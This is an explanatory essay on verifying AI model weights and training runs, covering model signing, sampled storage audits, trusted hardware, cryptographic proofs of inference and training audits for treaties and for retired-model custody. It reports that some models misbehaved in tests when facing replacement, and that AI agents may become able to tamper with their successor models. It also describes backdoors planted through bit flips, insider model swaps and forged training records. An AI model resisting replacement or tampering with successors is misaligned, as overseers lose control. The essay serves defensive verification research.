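Some developers publish their models' weights on model hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download and run them. Someone who downloads a model needs to know that it is the file the developer made. They don't need proof that someone else is storing it, because they have the whole file themselves. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that hubs don't indicate whether a file is the developer's original, and that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it.

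### One signature for many files

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) described the tool's signature format that June in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. They work at Google, the security firm HiddenLayer and the chipmaker NVIDIA, and credit contributors from IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Red Hat.

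A model usually consists of several files. A signing tool hashes each one, lists the hashes in a *manifest*, and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. To check the model, a user's program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and verifies the signature.

A single signature over the whole manifest also protects small files such as the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces, called *tokens*, that the model reads. An attacker who changes the tokenizer alters the model's input without touching the weights. The check fails if the tokenizer has been changed or comes from a different signed version than the weights.

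The developer can sign with an ordinary key pair, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the last option, in which the training software proves its identity and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, and the developer publishes the inclusion proof with the model, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

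The log serves the same purpose as in Certificate Transparency. An insider who signs a doctored model under the company's identity leaves a public entry, which the company can find if it watches the log. Signing with an ordinary key leaves no entry, so an insider who has the key can sign in secret.

Many signing keys use 256-bit elliptic curves, so an attacker may now be able to forge the signature. Users who kept the manifest from an earlier download can still check the weights against its hashes.

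Checking a signed model requires reading every file in the manifest. Anthoine and colleagues measured SHA-256 at 90 minutes per terabyte on one processor core. At that rate, a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights (140 GB) would take about 13 minutes. Several cores can share the work because each file has its own hash. Sixteen cores could hash a terabyte in under six minutes if the drives delivered 3 GB per second.

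Maruseac and colleagues want users to check the signature whenever they use the model, including when they deploy it in an application or build another model from it. A successful check shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. The signature stays valid even if the developer later deletes its own copy, so it doesn't show that the developer still has the files. It also doesn't show what happened before the signing, so a model poisoned during training can have a valid signature.

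### Small edits and random samples

Checking a sample of blocks against a Merkle root would be faster than hashing the whole file and would expose most substitute models. Fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights, so almost any block of a fine-tuned substitute would fail the check. Even if an attacker retrained only one of 80 equally sized layers, 1.25% of the file would change, and a sample of 460 blocks would detect the change 99.7% of the time.

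A careful attacker can change much less by finding the weights that most affect the model's behaviour. Researchers have planted a hidden trigger in an image classifier by flipping fewer than a hundred of the tens of millions of bits in its weights. The classifier still classified ordinary pictures nearly as accurately as before, but it put most pictures containing the trigger into a class the researchers had chosen.

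An attacker may need to make more changes than that to a large language model. But even if they altered a hundred blocks of the one-terabyte checkpoint, a sample of 460 blocks would include an altered block only about once in 5,300 audits. An erasure code doesn't help, because the computer runs the altered weights without decoding the file, so only a full read reliably detects this kind of tampering.

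Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider direct edits to weights a lower-priority threat because they are fairly easy to detect. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's error on test data jump above the value the developer recorded for that checkpoint. These checks catch crude damage but would miss a hidden trigger that leaves the test results unchanged.

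### Insiders and the reference hash

Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a *model swap*, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. Insiders are well placed to do this because engineers who train models have direct access to the weights and senior executives can often override security controls. Banerjee and Aarne consider insider attacks moderately likely. They also think AI agents may become able to tamper with their successor models.

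Their main defence against a swap is to sign checkpoints and verify them at each stage of development. They also recommend that several people approve each deployment, that someone independent confirm the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint, and that the company regularly compare the models it serves with reference hashes.

For training data, they recommend write-once drives, copies in separate places and periodic re-hashing. These measures would also suit frozen weights, since neither should change. A write-once drive stops an insider from editing the archived weights, but the insider can still direct the servers to a different file. The periodic check therefore has to cover the copies in use, and someone the insider can't influence has to keep the reference hash.

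The graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model can also hash its weights. This is faster than using a CPU core, and it checks the copy in the GPU's memory, which could differ from the copy on disk. An outsider who receives the result must still trust the company that the program actually hashed the copy in memory.

### A hash report from protected hardware

A trusted execution environment lets a verifier check which program hashed the weights. When a protected program starts, the processor hashes its code. The program loads the weights, hashes them and passes the result to the processor. The processor then signs a report containing both hashes and a random number from the verifier. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old report. The verifier checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hashes with those of the published program and the frozen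 weights.

According to the announcement of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, modern processors and some AI chips can already report on the software they run. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents research on using protected machines to secure the company's model weights and its users' data.

This approach keeps the weights secret and takes little more computation than hashing the file once. But the report describes only the moment of loading, so the verifier must be sure that the published program doesn't let anyone change the weights afterwards. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the verifier must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and trust that the chip doesn't leak secrets through side channels such as timing. Song adds that the method works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

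### Proving an answer from coded weights

A cryptographic proof can link an answer to a set of weights without requiring trust in any hardware. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving that a model with committed weights produced a given answer to a given prompt, bit for bit. AI companies have their own reason to want such proofs, which would expose an insider who tampers with a model in use. According to the workshop announcement, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype.

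Sable arranges the weights in columns of up to 2^23 (about 8.4 million) numbers and doubles the length of each column with a Reed-Solomon code. It builds Merkle trees over the coded columns and uses a hash of the trees' upper nodes as the commitment. The code spreads each weight over the whole coded column. For example, a column with the weights 3 and 5 becomes the formula 3 + 5x, and the coded column lists the formula's values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

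| Column | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weights 3 and 5 | 8 | 13 | 18 | 23 |
| A with the 5 changed to 6 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 27 |
| B: weights 2 and 7 | 9 | 16 | 23 | 30 |

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so two different columns of this kind match in at most one of the four positions. Changing a single weight in a full-length column of Sable changes more than half of the 16.8 million coded positions.

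The proof then connects the coded columns to the answer in four steps.

1. The server computes the answer and commits to all the intermediate results that the proof needs.
2. A protocol called *sumcheck* reduces the model's matrix multiplications to a few claims about random combinations of the weights. If the server used different weights, at least one claim is almost certainly false.
3. The server combines all the columns into one, using random multipliers, and shows that the combined column agrees with the claims.
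4. The verifier looks at 153 random positions. The server opens every column there, with hash paths, and the verifier checks that the opened values add up to the combined column.

Suppose the multipliers are 4 for column A and 1 for column B. The combined weights are 4 · 3 + 2 = 14 and 4 · 5 + 7 = 27. A server that used 6 instead of 5 would have to claim 14 and 31, which gives 14 + 31 · 3 = 107 at position 3. The check fails because the committed columns contain 18 and 23 there, and 4 · 18 + 23 = 95.

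Every weight contributes to the combined column, so a few openings can bind them all. This column is too long to send, so Sable repeatedly folds it in half, using new random multipliers each time, until 32 numbers remain. Sable also uses the random positions to check the folding.

A false claim passes the check at each random position with probability at most about 0.72, so it passes all 153 checks less than once in 10^22 attempts. The server derives the positions by hashing its own proof, so it could try many variations of the proof until it got favorable positions, which is called grinding. To make this harder, Sable requires about a billion hash computations for each attempt.

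The server needs all the weights to build the combined column, so a valid proof is also evidence that it had access to them that day. The proof guarantees only the answer, so a server that keeps both the real model and an altered copy can run the copy and still prove any answer on which the two agree. If a hidden trigger in the copy changes the answer, the server cannot produce a valid proof for it.

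The verifier has to get the commitment from someone other than the server. For an open model, anyone can compute it from the published weights. The verifier also needs the complete input. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an insider could activate a backdoor by swapping the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's message. Sable's verifier rejects a proof if its input contains a prefix that the client has not seen.

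### The price of an exact proof

Solberg tested Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion weights, using one GPU with 96 GB of memory.

| | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make the proof | 92.5 seconds | 397.5 seconds |
| Compared with computing the answer | 50 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Cost at rental prices | 6.4 cents | 28 cents |
| Size of the proof | 134.8 MiB | 345.7 MiB |
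| Time to check it on one processor core | 18.8 seconds | 40.2 seconds |

A 135 MiB proof is practical for an auditor's occasional check, but a chat service could hardly attach one to every reply. Solberg plans to replace each proof with a shorter one showing that the verifier would accept the original, but has built only parts of this.

Exact proofs also reduce the model's accuracy somewhat. Models normally run on floating-point numbers, and the last digits of a sum depend on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. One rounding difference can change a word and everything after it. Sable therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic with 8-bit weights, and the server has to run this version. In a test on Wikipedia text, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the converted model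 scored 81.8% and the original 83.2%.

The commitment covers the converted weights, so a signature on the original files doesn't apply to it. Because the conversion program is public and always gives the same result, a user can verify the signature on the original files, convert them and check that the commitment matches the converted weights.

### Cheaper proofs that check less

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid most of this work by checking a small part of the calculation. A neural network computes in layers of units, and each unit's value is a weighted sum of values from the layer before, passed through a fixed function. The server commits to the weights and every value. The verifier picks a random unit in the last layer and asks for its value, its weights and the values it depends on. If the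 calculation is right, the verifier picks one of those earlier units at random and repeats the check, and so on back to the input.

Checking single units scattered across the network worked badly, because two models' values tend to differ only in the later layers. A path always includes those layers and ends at the input, which the server can't change.

Anchuri and colleagues report that this cuts the server's proving time from minutes to milliseconds, though the proofs are moderately larger than those of existing cryptographic systems. They say zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole calculation, takes around 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion weights. In their experiments, the test always detected a substitute that behaved very differently from the real model, and several attempts to forge a convincing set of values failed.

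The method suits a customer who suspects a provider of saving money with a cheaper model, since even a modest chance of detection adds up over many requests. It offers little protection against a hidden trigger, because the altered model behaves almost exactly like the real one. Anchuri and colleagues say their test is very unlikely to detect a server that makes subtler changes to a language model's output, and they leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

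Song's system also relies on sampling, but it works with ordinary floating-point models and sets an explicit limit on undetected cheating. It proves that a random sample of the calculation's blocks was computed correctly, with allowance for rounding. At the default setting, a provider can skip or falsify just under half of the computational work and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Changes to a handful of weights could stay below either limit.

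*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly sampled layers and reports results for models from GPT-2 up to a Llama model with 70 billion weights, though the largest test was a single run. Sampling is weak against local tampering because a proof covering 8 of 80 layers would miss a change to one layer nine times out of ten. The system's commitments depend on a 254-bit elliptic curve, so they may no longer bind the server to one set of weights. Sable avoids this weakness by relying only on hash functions.

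### How 19,000 proofs give away a model

The code that exposes small changes also lets a client reconstruct the weights. In the column of two weights, suppose a client has seen 13 at position 2 and 23 at position 4. The line rises by 10 over two positions, so the second weight is 5 and the first is 13 − 2 · 5 = 3. Any two positions are enough. Similarly, a client can compute all 2^23 weights in a full-length Sable column from the values at any half of its 2^24 positions.

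Sable opens positions in groups of four, so a column has 2^22 groups, and each proof reveals 153 of them at random. As the proofs accumulate, they increasingly repeat groups that the client has already seen. After T proofs, the expected fraction of groups that the client has seen is

1 − e^(−153T / 2^22)

This reaches one half when T = 2^22 · ln 2 / 153, or about 19,000 proofs. Without repeats, about 13,700 would be enough. Every proof opens all the columns, so the client can recover the whole model at about that point by solving linear equations.

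Those 19,000 proofs cost the provider about $1,200, at 6.4 cents each. A service that issued one proof every second would reveal its model in a little over five hours if its clients pooled the proofs. Solberg therefore says that the system as built suits only models whose weights are already public.

Fewer proofs might be enough, in principle, to recover the weights. Each opened value is a 31-bit number and each weight has only 8 bits, so about 3,800 proofs contain as much information as the weights do. But recovering the weights from that many proofs would be much harder than solving linear equations, and may not be feasible.

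An auditor who requested one proof a day would need 52 years to collect 19,000. After one year, the auditor would have seen about 1.3% of each coded column. The proofs also reveal other values from the calculation, so 1.3% understates the leak.

For a closed model, the developer needs a commitment that hides the weights. The usual method is to append random numbers to each column before encoding it. If the developer appends a random 8 to the weights 3 and 5, the formula becomes 3 + 5x + 8x², and its value at position 2 is 45. In arithmetic modulo a prime, every other pair of weights also gives 45 for some random number, so one opened position reveals nothing about the weights. Each further opening needs another random number, so a fixed supply allows only a limited number of proofs.

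Solberg describes Anthropic's FlashProve, a system that hides the weights and has a limit of this kind. One commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch, after which the developer would have to make a new commitment. FlashProve has proved answers from a model with 400.7 billion weights, and its proofs take up about 18.8 MB per request.

Song's design avoids the limit by never showing the opened positions to the verifier. The server proves, inside the main proof, that the hidden values match the commitment, so clients cannot collect them. Song has not yet proved that the newest and most compact version of the prover keeps the weights secret.

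## Training records: committed checkpoints and sampled re-execution

A proof like Sable's links an answer to a set of weights but doesn't show how the developer made those weights. A hospital that pays a cloud company to train a model on its records may want evidence that the company used those records, ran every step it charged for and added nothing else. A regulator may want to know how much computing went into a model. In both cases, the party that trains the model is the prover and keeps a record of the run. The verifier re-runs a few randomly chosen pieces and compares the results with that record.

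Training changes a model's weights in many small *steps*. In each step, the computer takes a small batch of examples and calculates the *gradient*, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the errors on those examples. It then adjusts the weights slightly. One pass over all the training data is an *epoch*.

Repeating the whole run would take the verifier as much computation as it took the trainer. It would also prove little, because two legitimate runs that start from different random weights end with different, equally valid models. A short stretch of training is easier to check, because anyone who has the saved state at its start and the list of batches can repeat it and get nearly the same result.

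### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a protocol. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as step size. It encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it. The protocol was meant for owners who need to show they trained a disputed model, and for companies that spread training over workers they don't trust.

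The verifier first checks the starting weights. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present the stolen weights as random starting weights. Random starting weights follow a known distribution, which the verifier can test for. A trainer who started from an existing model has to supply that model's training record.

The verifier then re-runs the few largest updates in each epoch and accepts each one if the result is within a fixed distance of the saved weights. Updates from honest training tend to be small, so Jia and colleagues expected a forger's shortcuts to show up as large jumps. They argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training.

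*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed on small image models that forged training records can pass verification and take less computing to produce than honest training. The forger has the final model and invents a series of checkpoints leading up to it, so close together that the gaps are smaller than the verifier's tolerance. The forger then alters the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, so that training on them barely moves the weights. Each re-run therefore ends close enough to the next checkpoint to pass, and there are no large jumps for the verifier to find.

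The forger needed to be able to alter the data. Zhang and colleagues note that a verifier who knew the dataset beforehand could defeat the attack by checking that it was unchanged. In 2023, Fang led a further analysis, *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*, with all seven researchers who had proposed proof-of-learning. Newer schemes fix the data and the procedure before training starts, and choose at least some of the pieces to re-run at random after the trainer has committed to the record.

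### SciCheck, step by step

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a scheme in which one scientist trains a model and another checks the run.

1. The scientist posts a *blueprint* on a public ledger. It fixes the dataset, the model's design, the settings and the procedure for one attempt.
2. The scientist trains the model and divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, they save the complete state at the start, the list of batches and the weights at the end. The complete state includes the optimizer's running averages, which affect the size of each update.
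3. At the end of each epoch, they hash that epoch's saved data into a Merkle tree and post the root.
4. A random number that did not exist before the posting, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, selects some of the segments. The scientist keeps these and deletes the rest.
5. The verifier checks each selected segment against the root, loads its starting state, re-runs the 50 steps and measures the error.

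The error is the distance between the re-run's final weights and the committed ones, divided by the distance the weights moved during the re-run. Suppose a model has two weights, which start a segment at (3, 5) and move a distance of 0.5 to (3.4, 5.3) in the re-run. If the scientist committed (3.4, 5.29), the difference is 0.01 and the error is 0.02. If the scientist skipped the segment and committed the starting weights again, the error is 1.

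To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a model under the same blueprint, re-runs segments of that run, and allows ten times the largest error it finds.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the scheme on 1,620 training runs of three kinds of small model (100,000 to 500,000 weights), sampling ten segments from each run. The check rejected every run in which the scientist had corrupted gradients or training data throughout, because every segment was then wrong. As with missing blocks in a stored file, a scientist who fabricates a fraction s of the run has at most a (1 − s)^10 chance of passing.

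| Share of the run fabricated | Highest pass rate by the formula | Pass rate in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31 to 47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2 to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 47% came from an image classifier, and most of the excess was due to chance, because the draws missed the fabricated part more often than expected. The verifier would need 29 segments to have at least a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fabricated. The check rejected 4.4% of honest runs for the image classifier and none for two other kinds of model.

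SciCheck also compares statistics of the scientist's gradients with those from the verifier's own run. A forger can copy plausible statistics from real training, and none of the tested detectors could tell such runs from honest ones. Nearly all of the useful detection came from re-running sampled steps, which took under 1.5 seconds per submission. The whole procedure still took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because of the verifier's own run.

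### Draws that tell the trainer too much

Deleting each epoch's data as training proceeds cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but it also means that the draws for an epoch must appear before the run ends. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the number of draws is fixed at ten, a scientist who has seen the tenth knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it without risk.

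The runs in the tests lasted 25 epochs, so the chance that none of the ten draws falls in the last five is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A scientist who fabricates those five epochs and must commit the whole run before the draws will fail about 89% of the time. If the scientist can see the draws before committing, they can fabricate those epochs only when none of them will be checked, and never get caught.

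Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with the same small probability, so that past draws don't help predict later ones. Alternatively, the verifier can wait to select segments until the trainer has committed everything, which requires storing every checkpoint until then. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, recommend waiting where possible, because a provider that sees audits during training may learn the auditor's habits and move its tampering to pieces the auditor seems less likely to check.

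SciCheck has other gaps. Its tests chose all the segments to re-run at the start and did not implement the ledger. The protocol also doesn't yet require each segment to start where the last one ended, so a scientist could commit one run and submit the model from another. Comparing the committed hashes would prevent this. A scientist who tampered with a single segment, for example to plant a hidden trigger, would have been caught only 1.5 to 12% of the time.

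### Exact hashes and inexact re-runs

A hash works for checking the stored record, because the trainer has to produce exactly the bytes it committed to, but not for checking a re-run, because rounding can make the result depend on the order in which the machine adds numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

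Because GPUs vary the order of such sums, re-running the same training steps gives slightly different results, and the differences can grow as later steps build on them. Comparing hashes of the results would make these rounding differences look like fraud. Jin and colleagues use a hash to confirm that the provider has opened the data it committed to, then compare the re-run with that data numerically, within a tolerance.

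The tolerance has to be loose enough to accept honest training runs and tight enough to reject forged ones. For SciCheck's image classifier, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's run. In one test, the check sampled a segment in which the forger had computed only 35 of the 50 steps. The error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65, so the run passed.

### ReplayAudit and OVIG

Two other schemes from 2026 are for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. In both, the provider commits to the whole training record before anyone draws a sample, but the schemes handle rounding in opposite ways.

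*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) removes the need for a tolerance. The provider runs the GPU in a mode that always gives the same result, and the auditor uses the same type of GPU and software. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 re-run steps matched bit for bit. For a model with 7 billion weights, recording in this mode made training 13 to 50% slower, and longer texts slowed it most.

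*OVIG* lets the auditor use different hardware from the trainer. Before training, the customer or a third party re-runs honest steps on ten kinds of GPU and measures how much the gradients differ. The limits are three times the largest differences measured. They apply at many percentiles of the gradient's values, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few values.

The tests included an attacker who knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers while staying within them. The attack never succeeded, even with 2,000 steps between saved states. When the limit was instead on the overall distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, the attack succeeded on every target for one language model at that spacing. In a separate test without an audit, all ten such manipulations worked while the model's accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points,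 so testing the finished model would probably not have exposed them.

| | ReplayAudit | OVIG |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider stores | A hash of each step's record, and the full training state every five steps | The trained weights and any optimizer state, up to 2,000 steps apart |
| What the auditor re-runs | The steps from the last saved state to each sampled step | Whole intervals between saved states |
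| Test for a match | Every bit equal | Gradients within the limits |
| Example of a sample | 10 of 200 steps | 25 of 500 intervals |
| Chance of drawing a single bad item | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of drawing a bad item if 5% are bad | 41% | 73% |
| Extra cost | Training 13 to 50% slower, plus the audit | 14% more computing, including the audit |
| What the auditor sees | The weights and the sampled batches | The weights and the training data |

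OVIG's storage figures are calculated for a run of a million steps that trains 25 million weights. Saving a state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. At that spacing, a run of the same length that trained every weight of the one-terabyte checkpoint would save about 500 TB of weights, plus the optimizer's state.

Training has no equivalent of an erasure code to repair damage that a small sample misses, and one tampered interval might be enough to plant a hidden trigger. OVIG therefore requires the provider to put down a deposit, about $493 for the modelled job with 5% of intervals audited. It assumes that providers respond to financial incentives and that most of the committee that re-runs the intervals is honest.

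ReplayAudit tries to improve on plain random sampling. The provider reports the model's error and the size of the update at each step, and the auditor takes most of the sample from the 15% of steps that look most unusual. When the provider had quadrupled the learning rate (a multiplier on the size of each update) at a few points, this shortened the audit by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When the provider had skipped updates instead, those steps looked ordinary, and the audit took 38% longer than with a plain random sample. Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes using their knowledge of the planted deviations, which a real auditor would not have.

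The provider writes those reports, so it can lie in them. In one test on a model with 7 billion weights, the provider reported an update of size zero at step 35, but the auditor's re-run gave 0.085. The audit rejected the training run after 145 seconds, while the training took 363 seconds.

Both schemes reveal the weights to the auditor, so a company that keeps its model secret can't use them. Jin and colleagues' system re-runs the sampled pieces in a trusted execution environment on the provider's own machines, and the client receives only the verdict. The protected memory is too small for a whole large model, so each piece covers a few layers over a few steps. Recording slowed the training of models with 8 and 14 billion weights by 11 to 36%.

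### True records and undeclared runs

A commitment shows that a record has not changed since the trainer committed to it, but only re-running pieces of the training tests whether the record was true, and only for those pieces. A passed audit also doesn't show that the agreed data is sound, since a run on a poisoned dataset passes if the provider follows the procedure. Xia and colleagues put such poisoning outside their scope.

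A record also doesn't show that the run was the only one. A company could record the training of an approved model and train a second model without recording it. Zhao proved that agents' logs have the same gap. SciCheck's ledger keeps every rejected attempt, but the scientist's experiments before posting a blueprint stay private. Unrecorded training may not matter to a customer who wants one model fine-tuned correctly, but it would matter to governments that had agreed to limit AI training.

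### Records for treaties and regulators

Treaty proposals therefore combine training records with evidence about the chips. Shavit described an early version in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. The data centre would keep enough information about each training run to show how the weights in a snapshot were produced. Inspectors would also monitor chip sales, so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips. If the chips used for a secret run were under inspection, its weights would appear as a snapshot with no matching record.

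Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

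Sampled re-execution should be used with power sensors. A small cluster that both sides trust would repeat parts of the declared work, and the power readings would show whether that work accounts for all of the site's computing.

Baker and colleagues expect the methods that rely on staff to give some assurance with little preparation. They think the technical methods will probably remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. Their list of unsolved problems includes detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, the problem Zhang and colleagues exposed in 2021.

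*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a method that would keep the model secret. It uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. Before training, the company commits to the model's design, the data and the starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer at every step. The auditor later picks a step and some random entries in those results, and the company proves that it calculated them correctly. With 4,605 entries, the check almost never misses errors that affect 1% or more of a result.

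The company produces all these hashes itself, so it could publish a consistent set for calculations that never took place. The design therefore puts an auditor-owned device on the network cables between the machines. The device hashes the traffic, and the company's proofs have to match that traffic. It can't see traffic inside a single machine.

Each proof can also include a running total of the computing used so far, and no valid proof exists once the total passes a declared maximum. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry systemic risk, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that enforcement relies on companies' own reports.

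They estimate that a working prototype would take about three years, compared with six to ten for special verification chips. They put the extra cost to the company at 2 to 10% of a $100 million training run. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Most of the difference comes from proving only random samples and letting the GPUs do the calculation outside the proof.

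The 2 to 10% may be too low. Like ReplayAudit, the design needs GPUs that always give the same result, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow 1.6 to 8.2% for the resulting slowdown, based on a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. Xia and colleagues found a slowdown of 13 to 50% for a model of the same size, but they used different hardware and a different training method. The figures are therefore not directly comparable, though they suggest that the slowdown depends heavily on the set-up. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many of the largest now do.

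Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass, the part of each training step that calculates the gradient. They say nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model of even a million weights. They presumably mean in the arithmetic GPUs normally use, because they also describe VeriLoRA, which proves single fine-tuning steps for models with up to 13 billion weights after converting them to a simpler arithmetic. They write that the protocol itself would need rethinking if there turns out to be a fundamental obstacle to proving the backward pass.

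## Retired models kept by their maker: designing an audit of weight custody

A company that retires a model usually stores the weights itself, and outsiders have only its word that they still exist. On 4 November 2025, the AI company Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular old models, researchers want to study them, and, most speculatively, the models themselves may have interests.

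The promise covers storage but not access. When Anthropic retires a model, it keeps the weights, but the public can normally no longer use the model, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, is an exception because paying subscribers can still use it. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic declined to promise the same for every model.

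Anthropic has also revised the promise in its constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character it wants its models to have. There, Anthropic makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, and adds that it will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist.

That addition partly answers a 2025 criticism. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but noted that it ends with the company, and suggested a commitment that others would take over the weights until it was safe to release them. Mowshowitz also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who rejects the idea that current models have morally relevant preferences but fully supports archiving their weights. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on a blog about digital minds, calls the promise a good precedent but a doubtful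 way to help models directly. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) objects to how companies retire models, which storing the weights doesn't change.

There appears to be no outside check of the promise. In these documents, Anthropic names no auditor and publishes no hash of any model's weights. Users can at least see that Opus 3 still responds. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed six other models as retired, and requests to those fail on the company's own platforms.

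### An audit of the one-terabyte checkpoint

The tools from the earlier sections are enough to build a check. Suppose Anthropic or another company agrees to an audit of a one-terabyte checkpoint.

1. The company and the auditor set up a machine with no network connection, running software that both have inspected. The machine loads the weights and the files needed to run them, and the auditor confirms that this is the released model.
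2. The machine encrypts everything under a new random key, which stays with the company.
3. It adds 15% to the encrypted file with an erasure code.
4. It builds a Merkle tree over the coded blocks. The company keeps the coded file and the tree, and the auditor leaves with the 32-byte root.
5. Each day at noon, a random number decides whether to hold an audit, with a chance of one in thirty. If there is one, the same number selects 200 blocks.
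6. The company has three days to send those blocks with their paths. A missed deadline stays on the record as a failure.

This gives about 12 audits a year on unpredictable dates, so the company has to keep the file within reach all the time. There is about a 5% chance that any given 90 days pass without an audit.

The strength of the audit depends on the code. Assume that any set of coded blocks as large as the original file is enough to rebuild it. A company that can no longer rebuild the file then holds less than 1/1.15, or about 87%, of the coded blocks. By the r^k argument from the sentinel scheme, it passes an audit of 200 blocks with probability below

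(1/1.15)^200 ≈ 7.3 × 10^-13

which is less than one in a trillion. The audit has only an 87% chance of detecting the loss of 1% of the blocks, but the code can repair that much damage.

A Reed-Solomon code over the whole file satisfies the assumption. The machine treats each 4,096-byte block as a row of 1,024 four-byte numbers, so the file becomes a table with 1,024 columns and about 244 million rows. It then extends every column to about 281 million numbers, and each row of the longer table is one coded block. Any 244 million of these rows are enough to recover the whole table. The computation is heavy because the coded columns are about 17 times as long as Sable's, but the machine has to do it only once.

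Some fast codes weaken the result because they need slightly more than the original amount of data to rebuild a file. If the code needs 2% more, the chance of missing an unrecoverable loss rises to about one in 26 billion, and the auditor needs 231 samples to bring it back below one in a trillion. Juels and Kaliski's small chunks would be much worse. At their r of about 0.995, 200 samples would miss an unrecoverable loss 37% of the time, and the guarantee fails entirely if the company learns the secret shuffle.

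The sizes below follow from the design. The assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month is roughly what ordinary cloud storage costs.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coded file | 1,150 GB |
| Hash tree | 18 GB |
| Data read per audit | 0.82 MB of blocks and 0.19 MB of hashes |
| Data sent per audit | 1.0 MB |
| Data sent per year | About 12 MB |
| Storage per year, one copy | About $280 |
| Part of that due to the code and the tree | About $40 |

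*Model deprecations* lists 25 models, including those still in service. Companies rarely publish the size of their models, but if every model on the list took up a terabyte, storing one coded copy of each would cost about $7,000 a year, far less than paying the people who run the audit.

A company with a large budget has little reason to delete a model to save $280 a year. It is more likely to lose one through a botched migration, a forgotten key, a change of owner or a decision that nobody announces. Most of the risk in this audit therefore lies in the assumptions around the sampling formula rather than in the formula itself.

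### Keeping the weights from the auditor

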